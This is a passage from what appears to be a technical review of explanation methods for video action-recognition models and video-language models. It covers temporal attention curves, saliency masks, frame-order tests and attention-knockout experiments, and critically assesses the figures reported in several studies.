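| Cup on the table, hand above it | 0.2 | first | last |
| Hand closed round the cup | 0.6 | second | second |
| Cup in the air | 0.2 | last | first |

For both actions, the temporal curve peaks at the grip and the heatmaps can be bright on the hand and the cup. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network gives the two clips the same score for every class. It can't distinguish the actions, even though its curve peaks at the moment most people would choose. The colour stream in Zang and colleagues' network comes close to this case, although their optical-flow streams do receive the direction of movement.

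A video transformer can distinguish a clip of a cup rising from one of a cup falling, because its tokens encode frame positions and exchange information across frames. Its attention maps may still look the same for both clips. Someone who watches the video next to the attention curve will see the cup rise or fall, but that information comes from the video, not the weights. The label depends on whether the cup is higher after the grip than before it, which is a relation between frames, while a curve or heatmap gives one number for each frame or region. Tests that block links between frames inside a model come closer to measuring such relations.

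### How much action recognition depends on appearance

Models can often name an action without using motion. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, call this static bias. It includes background bias, where the model predicts the label largely from the scene, and single-frame bias, where one frame is enough. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) defines static information as what arises from single frames, and dynamic information as what arises from several frames together. By this definition, a temporal curve can reflect only static information, for example by marking the one frame in which a tennis racket is visible.

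A simple test is to change the frame order and see whether performance falls. In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) tested I3D, a 3D convolutional network, on whole clips played backwards. *Concepts in Motion* cut each video into short windows and shuffled the windows before its classifier, MoTIF, made a prediction.

| Model and change | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
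| I3D, clips reversed | KTH (six actions, plain background) | F1 0.86 | F1 0.80 |
| I3D, clips reversed | Something-Something-V2 | F1 0.43 | F1 0.09 |
| MoTIF, windows shuffled | UCF-101 | 94.7% | 94.5–94.6% |
| MoTIF, windows shuffled | HMDB51 | 79.9% | 77.1–78.5% |
| MoTIF, windows shuffled | Breakfast (cooking) | 87.3% | 85.2–86.6% |
| MoTIF, windows shuffled | Something-Something-V2 | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
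| MoTIF, order shuffled | Synthetic sequences | 87.0% | 21.1% |

In the synthetic sequences, only order determines the class, and chance accuracy is about 20%. MoTIF can therefore use order when the class depends on it, but it hardly needs order to classify UCF-101 videos. A temporal map for a UCF-101 video is thus poor evidence that the model used the order in which the action unfolded.

On Something-Something-V2, I3D lost about four fifths of its F1 score when videos were reversed, while MoTIF lost about a tenth of its accuracy when windows were shuffled. These results can be reconciled because reversal turns many of these actions into their opposites, so a model that follows direction will give the wrong label. Shuffling windows leaves any motion within a window intact, and the encoder behind these MoTIF figures was adapted to video. The small drop is therefore weaker evidence that MoTIF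 relies on appearance than *Concepts in Motion* takes it to be.

Background bias persists in newer kinds of model. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found it in classifiers, in models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, and in video-language models, though these relied on the background less. CLIP's bias was strongest when a distinctive background always accompanied the same action.

The task also affects which features saliency highlights. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), saliency followed the raised arm and the release of the ball when models had to recognise a basketball shot, but shifted to the person's static appearance when models from the same family had to recognise who was shooting. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) tests motion by itself, using videos in which random dots or noise follow the motion in a real clip. A single frame shows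 almost nothing, so a model that still recognises the action must be combining frames.

Saha and colleagues show how a heatmap can mislead about a model's reliance on motion. They applied Grad-CAM to Video Swin, a video transformer, for the class "playing tennis". In one clip the map was bright on the moving rackets. In another it was bright on the court but not on the players, which suggests background bias. They then tested whether the class score was sensitive to concepts such as a tennis racket, using both moving examples and still pictures repeated to fill a clip. In the last layer, the score was sensitive only to the moving examples. However, repeated stills are unusual inputs, and the test covered one class with about 30 videos, so it doesn't establish how much this model relies on motion.

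### Two networks with different ways of handling time

Mänttäri and colleagues asked whether how a network handles time changes what information it uses. They compared I3D, which treats time like a third spatial dimension, with a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the frames in order and updates a running state. Neither network has attention weights, so the explanations are saliency maps.

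For space they used Grad-CAM. For time they learned a mask with one value $m_t$ between 0 and 1 per frame, by minimising

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_{t+1} - m_t|^{3} + F_c(x_m)$$

where $F_c(x_m)$ is the class score for the masked clip. A value of 1 replaces a frame with a copy of the one before it, so a run of ones freezes the video. The first term penalises long masks, the second penalises jumps between neighbouring values, and the third favours masks that lower the score. The result should be a short, mostly unbroken stretch whose motion the network needs.

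| Average | I3D | Convolutional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Mask length, Something-Something-V2 (16 frames) | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Mask length, KTH (32 frames) | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| Bright areas per frame, Something-Something-V2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Bright areas per frame, KTH | 1.1 | 32.6 |

I3D depended on shorter stretches of video than the LSTM and had fewer bright areas, which were also closer to the centre on Something-Something-V2. The smoothness and continuity of the masks are weak evidence about either network, because the second term encourages them. The difference in length is better evidence, since the same penalties applied to both networks. But the length penalty often kept the LSTM's mask too short to lower its score fully, so 9.9 frames is probably an underestimate. I3D also has over nine times as many parameters as the LSTM and was more accurate, even on the eleven classes that Mänttäri and colleagues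 chose because the two performed similarly.

The temporal masks and spatial heatmaps each added information. In a clip of two objects passing each other, I3D's mask covered only the frames in which they first pass. Its heatmaps were less informative about timing. They often highlighted the middle of the picture before anything moved, and in one clip they still did so after the object had left the frame. But the mask can't locate anything within a frame. When someone lifted a transparent ruler off a tiled floor, I3D classified the clip as "taking one of many similar things on the table". The mask marked the lifting in the last four frames, where the heatmaps were also bright on two lines in the floor that resemble the ruler's outline. Together, the mask and heatmaps suggest why I3D misclassified the clip, though nobody tested this by editing out the lines.

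Neither explanation showed whether the direction of movement mattered to the model. In a clip of two objects moving apart, freezing the important frames cut I3D's score from 0.994 to 0.083, while reversing them only cut it to 0.856. The model relied on movement in those frames, but its answer stayed the same when they were reversed, perhaps because the objects still ended up farther apart. For a clip of hand-clapping, freezing cut the score from 0.999 to 0.026 and reversing left it unchanged, as expected for a movement that looks the same forwards and backwards. A mask learned by freezing frames cannot distinguish these cases from one where direction is decisive.

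In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2021), Li, Wang and colleagues learned a single mask over every pixel of every frame and scored it separately in space and time. They used a 3D convolutional network and a recurrent network, trained separately on each dataset. To score the mask in time, they joined each kitchen clip to neighbouring footage without the action and checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the action. It did only 34% of the time for the convolutional network and 31% for the recurrent one, because the masks tended to highlight frames at the ends of the video. Favouring masks that formed connected volumes in space and time raised these figures to 47% and 49%.

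On a subset of UCF-101, the same change raised the share of frames in which the heatmap's brightest point fell on the person from 47.6% to 56.7% for the convolutional network, and from 47.2% to 52.7% for the recurrent one. On the recurrent network, an older method based on backward propagation scored lower than the smoothed mask on the spatial test (46.5%) but higher on the temporal test (57%). The temporal test had only 100 clips, so that lead may be due to chance. Still, a good spatial score doesn't guarantee a good temporal one. Grad-CAM couldn't be included in the temporal test on the convolutional network because pooling had left only two distinct maps for 16 frames. An animated heatmap can therefore appear to follow a video while containing almost no information about time.

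### Subtracting the still picture

A more direct way to isolate motion is to take it out of the input. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, did this with a 3D convolutional network that reached 75% accuracy on UCF-101. They first computed a relevance map for the video by passing the class score backwards through the layers. Then they repeated each frame to make a motionless clip, computed its map for the same class, and subtracted:

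$$R_t^{\text{motion}} = R_t^{\text{video}} - R_t^{\text{still}}$$

In a video of pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene as relevant, especially edges. After subtraction, the man's head and the core of his body remained, mainly at the highest and lowest points of the exercise. In a tennis serve, the ball and the player's upper body remained, although the original map had hardly distinguished them from the lawn and a building. The subtraction thus recovered information about place and time that a single map had mixed together.

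The subtraction can mislead because the network may process the still clip differently from the video. If part of the pull-up bar has a relevance of 0.3 in the video and 0.5 in the still, the result is −0.2. This could be misread as motion counting against the class when the network may just have relied more on the bar once the movement was gone. For four of the frames, shown as stills, the network predicted wall push-ups, a golf swing and twice a clean and jerk. These errors don't prove that it needed motion, because each still also lacked whatever the other frames showed. Hiley and colleagues call their method an approximation, and *Local Agnostic Video Explanations* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee, 2024) reports that they later acknowledged its weaknesses. Their replacement starts from the video's own relevance map and filters out regions whose relevance stays nearly constant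 over time.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, learn two masks together on a model whose weights stay fixed. Their example is a kitchen robot that recognises "put-down plate". If the model recognises the plate and guesses the action from context, a hand covering the plate could cause an error. If it instead recognises the downward movement and guesses the object, it could mistake lowering a lid for putting down a plate. A single combined map can't distinguish these two cases.

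The appearance mask keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest. The motion mask keeps some frames and replaces each of the others with a copy of the nearest kept frame. On kitchen datasets, the model predicts the noun and verb separately, so the method searches for small masks that preserve both outputs, such as "plate" and "put down". A further penalty stops the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded. Across three datasets, these masks mostly did better than earlier methods in deletion tests and were about five times sparser than the strongest competitor's.

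The separation between the appearance and motion masks is far from clean. The verb affected the appearance mask almost as strongly as the noun did (a ratio of 0.85), and the noun affected the motion mask more strongly than the verb did (1.23). Something-Something-V2 has no separate nouns and verbs, so Vasu and colleagues steer the motion mask towards frames with a lot of movement. This will make the mask look sensible whatever the model uses. The masks also don't solve the problem of the cup, because the same frames and pixels could be enough for both "pick up" and "put down", and only the model's verb output would distinguish them.

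### Training attention to be smooth and single-peaked

*Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) combines both kinds of attention in one network. A small convolutional network gives each location in frame $i$ a value between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the frame's features by this mask. The values come from a sigmoid, so unlike softmax attention weights they don't have to add up to one, and the mask can be close to 0 across a whole frame. A recurrent network then computes new weights for the masked frames at each step $t$, much as the captioning system of Yao and colleagues did before each word. The softmax weight $w_{t,i}$ depends on the masked frame $i$ and the recurrent network's current state. With 25 frames and 25 steps, each video has 25 temporal curves, one per step.

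Meng and colleagues added three penalties in training. One makes the spatial mask smooth, and another pushes its values towards 0 or 1. The third encourages each temporal curve to have a single peak:

$$\sum_t \sum_i \max\left(0,\; w_{t,i-1}\,w_{t,i+1} - w_{t,i}^2\right)$$

Neighbouring weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, while 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 incur none. The reasoning is that a short clip usually contains one action. But a model might otherwise use both the start and end of a movement, for example to tell picking up from putting down, and the penalty discourages a curve with peaks at both. In that case, a single peak is partly a product of training, much like the unbroken masks of Mänttäri and colleagues.

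| Version | HMDB51 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 53.07% | 87.11% |
| Without spatial attention | 51.98% | 85.78% |
| Without temporal attention | 52.25% | 85.86% |
| Without the single-peak penalty | 52.05% | 86.10% |

Both kinds of attention added about one point. On HMDB51, temporal attention without the single-peak penalty did slightly worse than no temporal attention, so the gain seems to depend on the penalty as much as on weighting frames.

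The localisation tests measured how well the highlighted areas matched what people had marked. Meng and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted part of each frame and counted it as correct if its overlap with the labelled box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the model scored 67.0%, against 54.3% for a method trained on boxes. At 0.3, it scored 30.7% against 37.8%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mask covers the important parts of an action while the labels cover the whole person. For localisation in time, the score fell from 70.0% at a threshold of 0.1 to 17.9% at 0.5, so the attention curve usually overlapped the action but seldom matched its extent. The model still beat two earlier methods at every threshold, although the test excluded videos with more than one label, which favours a model trained to produce one peak.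 These results are strong for a network trained without boxes or start times. However, they measure plausibility, and no test hid the highlighted regions or frames to see whether the prediction changed.

### Reading both maps from one transformer

In *STAA*, Wang and Liu (2024) take the spatial and temporal maps from the last layer of TimeSformer. They average the attention weights over heads and patches to get a curve over the frames, and over heads alone to get a heatmap for each frame. Their equation for the weights describes joint attention over all the patches in the video, but the 78.0% accuracy they quote is for the divided-attention version, so it is unclear which weights they averaged to get the curve. The raw heatmaps flickered and spread over whole frames, so an "enhanced" version keeps only the values at least one standard deviation above their frame's mean and sets the rest to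 zero.

They compared four methods on 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos:

| Method | Faithfulness score | Monotonicity | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Shapley values for eight segments) | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME (regions within frames) | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| Raw attention | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| Enhanced attention | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

The speed advantage is real, since the model has already computed the weights. The other two columns don't support the claim that enhanced attention explains the model best. The faithfulness score hides the 70% of regions ranked most important and measures how far the normalised prediction $f$ moves:

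$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |f(x_i) - f(x_i \setminus s_i)|$$

Under Wang and Liu's formula, a score near 1 means that masking barely changed the prediction, although they write that it means a large change. By that formula, hiding the regions marked by enhanced attention moved the prediction by 0.156 on average, and hiding those marked by raw attention moved it by 0.810. Unless their code computes something else, their ranking should be reversed, and raw attention did best.

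Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the share of the video hidden and the drop in the class probability. Hiding 90% of a video will usually lower the probability more than hiding 10%, whatever the order, so even a random ranking could score well. Wang and Liu report no score for a random ranking. The negative values for SHAP and LIME would mean that hiding more of the video tended to lower the probability less, which is odd enough to suggest a problem with the test. LIME also explained a different model, which classifies single frames. The test of attention hides regions and frames together, so its score can't separate the effect of the temporal curve from that of the spatial heatmap.

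Later methods handle time more carefully. *SoccerLens* (2026) applies the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues to each frame of a 30-second football clip, then adds temporal attention because the frame-by-frame version misses dependencies over time. *READ* averages each frame's spatial map to get a score, then corrects for the frame's position, because even good heatmaps can otherwise add up to a biased curve over time. In the video model it explains, one pass runs backwards through the clip and ends with the first frame, right next to the point where the classifier reads the result. *READ* therefore divides each frame's average by the square root of a measure of how much any content in that position could contribute.

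### Attaching moments to named concepts

MoTIF, the classifier in *Concepts in Motion*, links its temporal maps to words. A language model that accepts images first proposes objects and actions, such as "bow" and "shoot", from the training videos. A pretrained image-and-text model then measures how well each window of a video matches each of these concepts. The results form a table of activations $x_{t,c}$, with a row for each window $t$ and a column for each concept $c$.

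Attention operates within one column at a time. Before the softmax, the score between windows $t$ and $u$ for concept $c$ is

$$q_{t,c}\,k_{u,c} = \theta_Q^{(c)}\,\theta_K^{(c)}\,x_{t,c}\,x_{u,c}$$

where the two $\theta$ values are learned numbers, and where $x$ also includes a signal for the window's position. If the position signal is small and the other factors are positive, the largest weight goes to the window where the concept is most active, whichever window is being updated. For activations of 1, 3 and 1 and a $\theta$ product of 0.5, the middle window gets a weight of 0.58 when the model updates the first window and 0.91 when it updates the middle one. This probably explains the vertical stripes in the map for "bagel" in a video of someone making a sandwich, where many windows draw on the same few.

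It also shows why *Concepts in Motion* warns against reading a temporal peak alone. The peak doesn't depend on the class, and a strongly visible concept may contribute nothing to the answer. MoTIF therefore provides a second temporal measure. It multiplies each window's updated activations by the classifier's weights for class $k$, adds them up to get a window score $s_t^{(k)}$, and computes

$$\pi_t^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(s_t^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u^{(k)}/\tau)}$$

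where $\tau$ sets how sharply the result favours the top window. The advice is to read the attention map together with the concept's presence in the window and its contribution to the class.

An intervention test with random controls compared what mattered with when it mattered. The figures are the share of predictions that stayed the same after four removals:

| Removed | Breakfast | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
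| Top concepts, throughout the video | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Random concepts, throughout the video | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Top windows, with all their concepts | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| Random windows, with all their concepts | 96.0% | 88.6% |

Removing the top windows affected predictions more than removing random ones, so the temporal ranking has some value. But most predictions stayed the same without the top windows, probably because other windows showed the same concepts. The identity of the concepts explained far more of the outcome than their timing did.

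Sometimes an explanation must show when a concept affected the prediction. MoTIF labelled one Something-Something-V2 clip "pretending to scoop something up" when the person really did scoop it up. Setting the concept "pouring" to zero in only the first window corrected the answer. Neither a heatmap nor an unlabelled curve could have shown that correction. Such cases were not typical. Among 30 errors per dataset, editing up to four concepts in single windows fixed 20% on Breakfast and 30% on HMDB51, while editing concepts throughout the video fixed 80% and 83%.

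In the human evaluation, eight people compared two explanations of the same prediction. One listed eight concepts for the whole video, and the other listed four of those plus four concepts tied to a particular time window. Over 72 ratings, people preferred the version with the window 55.6% of the time and the version without it 23.6% of the time, and they had no preference in 20.8% of ratings. Scoring each preference as +1, 0 or −1 gives an average of 0.319 in favour of the window (95% confidence interval 0.083 to 0.542). People seem to like having a moment attached to a concept, but they weren't asked to predict the model's behaviour or spot its errors, and the lists didn't include the attention maps.

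Letting attention mix the concepts instead of keeping them separate raised accuracy on Something-Something-V2 by up to 10.1 points, but made it harder to trace a prediction to any one concept. Even with an encoder fine-tuned on that dataset, MoTIF reached only 44.8% there, against 76.8% for VideoMAE V2, a conventional video model. On UCF-101, the gap between VideoMAE V2 and the best version of MoTIF was just over one point. MoTIF's explanations therefore involve little loss of accuracy where appearance is nearly enough to determine the label, and the most where the label depends on the order of events. Researchers have also tried using movements as concepts, represented by short body trajectories, and have tested these with users.

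## Cutting attention links inside video-language models

A video-language model compares frames through attention links, each of which lets one token receive information from another. In a method called attention knockout, researchers cut chosen links while the model runs and check whether its answer changes.

### How attention knockout works

Most video-language models line up the tokens of all the frames in order, followed by the tokens of the question. Under causal attention, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this with a mask, which has an entry $M_{ij}$ for the link through which token $i$ attends to token $j$. Before the softmax, the model adds this entry to the link's score, giving $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij}$. An entry of 0 leaves the link open, while minus infinity closes it because the exponential is then zero. The model's own mask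 closes the links to all later tokens, and a researcher can close others in the same way. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cutting the first link changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

The researcher runs the model normally and records the probability of its answer, then cuts the links over a range of layers and runs it again. Cutting the links in a single layer usually does little, because residual connections carry the information to the next layer, where intact links can still pass it on. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) therefore cuts them in nine neighbouring layers at a time, following earlier work on text models by Geva and colleagues (2023). Cutting five or thirteen layers at a time also clearly lowered the probability.

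Knockout supports causal claims because it compares two runs that differ only in whether the links are cut. The pixels, the question and the model's parameters stay the same, so the cut must have caused any change in the answer. A picture of the attention weights comes from a single run, so it doesn't provide this comparison. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) also argue that a causal explanation requires intervening on the links. Knockout also avoids the black flashes and sudden jumps caused by removing frames from the input.

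A large change shows only that the answer depended on those links, not what information they carried. A small change doesn't rule out that the links carried information, since the same information may have reached the answer by another route. The effect also depends on how the links are cut. Du and colleagues, who used knockout to find the heads that best locate an event in time, set weights to zero after the softmax. In the example above, this leaves weights of 0, 0.24 and 0.09, so the token receives less information overall instead of more from the remaining links.

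### Where frames exchange information

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model, on 874,000 video examples and gave it eight frames per video. They tested it on five tasks from TVBench, a benchmark designed so that a single frame is rarely enough to answer a question. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, then cut all attention links from each frame to earlier frames in one half of the model's 32 layers.

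| Task | Options | Accuracy lost, first half cut | Accuracy lost, second half cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action or its opposite | 2 | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2% | 0.7% |
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0% | 0.8% |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8% | 1.2% |

Accuracy on these questions starts at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. The last column controls for this, since the same kind of cut in the later layers had almost no effect. The information that matters therefore passes between frames in the first half of the network.

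The number of answer options explains part of the difference between tasks. A model reduced to guessing at random would lose about half of its correct answers with two options and three quarters with four. The cut caused about a third of that loss on questions about the order of scenes and about four fifths on questions about the number of moving objects. The model probably kept many of its correct answers because it could still compare frames through the question's tokens, which could attend to every frame.

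When the model answered in its own words, some of its errors reversed the action. It described a person standing up as sitting on a chair, and a sphere moving right as moving left. The same cuts had little effect on most tasks in the original image model, which had not yet been trained on video, so the model seems to have learned to use these links during video training.

*Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* (Keye-Video Team, 2026) reports the same division in five newer models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families, with up to 30 billion parameters and 16 frames per video. The models kept 68% to 81% of their original choices when links between frames were cut in the lower half of the layers. Extending the cut to all layers changed that share by at most 3.1 percentage points. Attention weights between frames in the upper layers may therefore peak sharply on links that hardly affect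 the models' choices.

The models answered only 7.5% to 20% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so most of the choices they kept were wrong. In the most accurate model, the cut lowered accuracy on temporal questions from 20% to 5%, but this was a difference of only six answers, from eight correct to two.

### When objects and actions become readable

Kim and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what the video tokens contain at each layer. This method takes a token's vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which turns vectors into words, to find the highest-scoring word. In a 13-billion-parameter version of their model, words for objects, such as "bag" and "table", appeared in very early layers, while words for actions and directions, such as "sit" and "up", appeared from the middle layers onward. The object words first settled on the objects, and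 the action words then appeared mostly on other tokens, with "sit" appearing around a seated person. A bright patch beside a person may therefore carry information about what the person is doing, even if it shows only floor.

*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on similar models but found that objects and actions both became readable only in the middle to late layers. Its test was stricter because a token's top word had to name the particular object or action in question. Kim and colleagues counted any of 19 listed object words and normalised the counts, so a few matches in the early layers could look like a clear rise. Both studies found that actions are not readable in the early layers.

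The logit lens detects information only once it resembles a word. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can find information in other forms. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) used a probe to recover frame order from Qwen3-VL-4B. Its accuracy rose from 27% at the third layer to 84% by the twentieth, which also suggests that the model computes frame order in its middle layers.

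Much of this information doesn't reach the answer. In *ORDO* (2026), a probe on the video tokens in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished speeding up from slowing down with 80% accuracy. On the last token, from which the model produces its answer, accuracy never exceeded 62%. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether a video ran forwards or backwards scored 73.1% in the image encoder but 53.0%, close to chance, in the late layers of the language model. But the probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

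*Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reversing a video changes the last token's vector. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the change peaked in the middle to late layers and then shrank. The peak was much smaller when the question had nothing to do with time, such as whether the scene was indoors. Blocking the last token's attention lowered the correct answer's probability most when the blocked layer was near the peak. The block kept the last token from attending to the question as well as the video, so it doesn't isolate temporal information. But together with the probes, the result suggests that a model can attend to the right moment and still give the wrong answer because it encodes the order of events and then loses that information.

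### The last frame can carry information from earlier ones

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, traced the flow of information backwards from the answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used TempCompass, a benchmark about actions, speed, direction, change and order. The model took eight frames from each video and merged them in pairs, leaving four. Shi and colleagues cut five layers at a time and subtracted the correct answer's original probability from its new one. (Kim and colleagues divided the change by the original probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is 20 points on the first measure and 25% on the second, so the probability changes in the two studies are not directly comparable.)

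Blocking attention from the answer token to the video had almost no effect, while blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by more than 40 points on some tasks. Blocking attention from the question to the video did the most damage around layer 15, and blocking attention between frames did the most around layer 10. Information therefore seems to pass first between frames, then from the video to the question, and finally from the question to the answer.

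Shi and colleagues then let the question attend to only one of the four frames. On multiple-choice questions, the correct answer's probability fell by more than 8 points when that frame was the first, but typically by less than 2 when it was the last. Causal attention explains the difference, because tokens in the last frame can attend to the other three frames, while tokens in the first frame can't attend to any later frame.

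Heavy attention to the last frame can therefore carry information from earlier frames. For example, if the last frame shows a cup in the air, that frame's tokens may encode that the cup was on the table before. The model could then answer "picking up" even if the question's tokens attend only to the last frame. Someone looking at the temporal curve would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the start of the movement.

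This also means the blank-video correction could hide the frame through which the evidence reached the question. A frame that draws attention even in a blank video may still gather information from other frames when the video is real.

The last frame is not a complete summary of the video, though. In the single-frame test, the question tokens could still attend to the other frames outside the five layers where attention was cut. When Shi and colleagues limited the question tokens to the last frame in all of layers 10 to 20, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.2 points across five sets of questions. Deleting all the video tokens from layer 20 onward changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A heatmap from this model's final layers, which people might choose because those layers are closest to the answer, would therefore show attention to tokens that the model no longer needs.

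Another test limited the attention links through which the last frame gathers information. When each token could attend only to nearby positions in all earlier frames, the score fell by less than 1 point. It fell more when each token could attend only to the whole previous frame, even though this gave it about as many tokens to attend to. Links to distant frames thus seem to matter more than a full view of the previous one.

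### Which token's attention to draw

The finding that the answer token hardly needs the video probably depends on the type of question. Shi and colleagues' prompts already contained the possible answers or a statement to judge. Kim and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, information from the video reached the answer mainly through the words of the correct option. When they removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence, the last token received information directly from the video in the middle layers.

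Testa and colleagues tested this with 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair was true, and the other differed in a detail, such as "before" instead of "right after". In both Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, visual information entered mainly at the tokens of the two sentences. So for a multiple-choice question, a heatmap of attention from the option tokens is likely to reveal more than a heatmap of attention from the answer token. For an open question, the answer token may be the better choice.

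The route that information takes through the model doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. When Kim and colleagues examined wrong answers about actions, information from the wrong option reached the last token in much the same way as information from the correct option does in a right answer. Cutting the links between frames made some of these errors less likely and others more likely. The exchange between frames had apparently produced the errors that became less likely. In the other cases, the model seems to have relied on what single frames showed, and the exchange had made the errors less likely.

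### Do "begins" and "ends" contradict the last-frame result?

Kim and colleagues also drew attention maps for single words in the question. In one video, the word "begins" attended to a blue sphere at the start, and "ends" attended to the sphere and a green square at the end. The attention from "begins" to the start may seem odd if the last frame gathers information from the whole video.

The two results are compatible. The maps show which frames particular words attend to, while the single-frame test measures how much worse the answer gets when the whole question loses access to the other frames. If the last frame also held the information that "begins" takes from the first, blocking the first frame would do little harm. The single-frame results are also averages over many questions, most of which may not depend on the beginning, whereas the maps are a few selected examples. Finally, the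 results come from different models, one an image model that Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned on eight separate frames and the other a model built for video that merged its frames in pairs.

Showing a real conflict between an attention map and the effects of blocking links would require testing both on one model. If blocking the link from "begins" to the opening frames left the answer unchanged, but blocking its link to the last frame changed it, the map would be misleading about where the model got its information. Kim and colleagues instead cut the links between frames and redrew the maps. The words then attended to the frames closest to the question, regardless of what the words meant.

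Under causal attention, the first frame's tokens never attend to other frames, so cutting the links between frames leaves them unchanged. The shift in attention must come from changes in the later frames or in the word "begins", which also takes in information from the video. The original peak at the start of the video therefore depended on more than the content of the start. Perhaps exchanging information between frames marks the later ones as "not the beginning", so they receive less attention.

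### Reversed frames and position codes

A model can learn the order of frames from the sequence in which they arrive or from position codes, which mark where each token belongs. Shi and colleagues tested the two separately in Qwen2.5-VL. Reversing the codes while leaving the frames in order lowered the correct answer's probability by 1.1 to 1.8 points, while reversing the frames with their original codes attached lowered it by up to 15.45 points. They concluded that the model gets information about time mainly from causal attention, in which each frame is processed using those before it.

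Rahman points out that this measure doesn't separate confusion from a correct description of the reversed video, since both lower the probability of the original answer. Rahman repeated the test on newer models and counted both the original answer and the one that fits the reversed video. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2.

| Model and task | Frames and codes reversed: reversed answer | Only frames reversed: reversed answer | Only frames reversed: original answer |
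|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, direction of movement | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2, direction of movement | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL, order of scenes | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2, order of scenes | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Qwen3-VL mostly described the video as it played. Molmo2 did so only when the position codes matched the frames; otherwise, it followed the codes and described events in their original order. The account by Shi and colleagues therefore doesn't hold for every video-language model.

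The difference probably has something to do with causal attention. Molmo2 lets video tokens attend to later frames as well as earlier ones, so the last frame has no special access to the others and there is less reason to expect it to gather their information. But causal attention can't be the whole explanation, because PerceptionLM, a third family of models, uses it and still fell between the other two.

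Shi and colleagues also repeated the single-frame test on reversed videos, using yes-or-no questions whose correct answer changes with the direction. The pattern flipped, with access to only the last frame now lowering the probability they tracked the most and access to only the first frame raising it. This would make sense if they were still tracking the answer to the original video, since the last frame would then hold the best evidence for the opposite answer. On that reading, the last frame contains information about order as well as what the earlier frames showed.

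Zhang and colleagues reversed the videos for questions that three models had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 79% for Qwen2.5-VL and to about 54% for two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, while a mild local reordering lowered it by only 3 to 10 points. They suggest that the models mostly accumulate evidence frame by frame, and that recent frames have more influence. A model that ignored order completely would not have lost this much accuracy. For questions about sequence, though, some of the answers marked wrong may have correctly described the reversed video.

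### Object tokens and temporal heads

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evidence about an object stays in the tokens that cover it. They replaced the tokens inside a box around the object with an average image token, which carries no specific content. In a video-trained LLaVA-NeXT model, erasing about 354 object tokens this way lowered accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while erasing 900 random tokens lowered it only to 89.3%. Replacing the object's visual tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel", brought accuracy back up to 82.9%, which suggests that the main thing lost in the erasure was the object's identity.

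The gap between object tokens and random ones is probably exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong when they masked the object, which makes a steep fall in accuracy almost certain. Random tokens are also scattered, so their neighbours can fill in the missing information, while the object's tokens form a solid block. A block of the same size elsewhere in the frame would be a fairer control. The test does show that the model used the object to answer these questions, but Zhang and colleagues chose the tokens by bounding box rather than by attention, so it isn't evidence that attention maps find the right object.

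In a knockout experiment on the same model, cutting the attention links from the object's tokens to the answer token in all layers lowered accuracy by 32 points, far less than erasing the object's tokens did. Much of the information about the object must therefore have reached the answer through other tokens. A heatmap of the answer token's attention could be dim over an object that the answer depends on.

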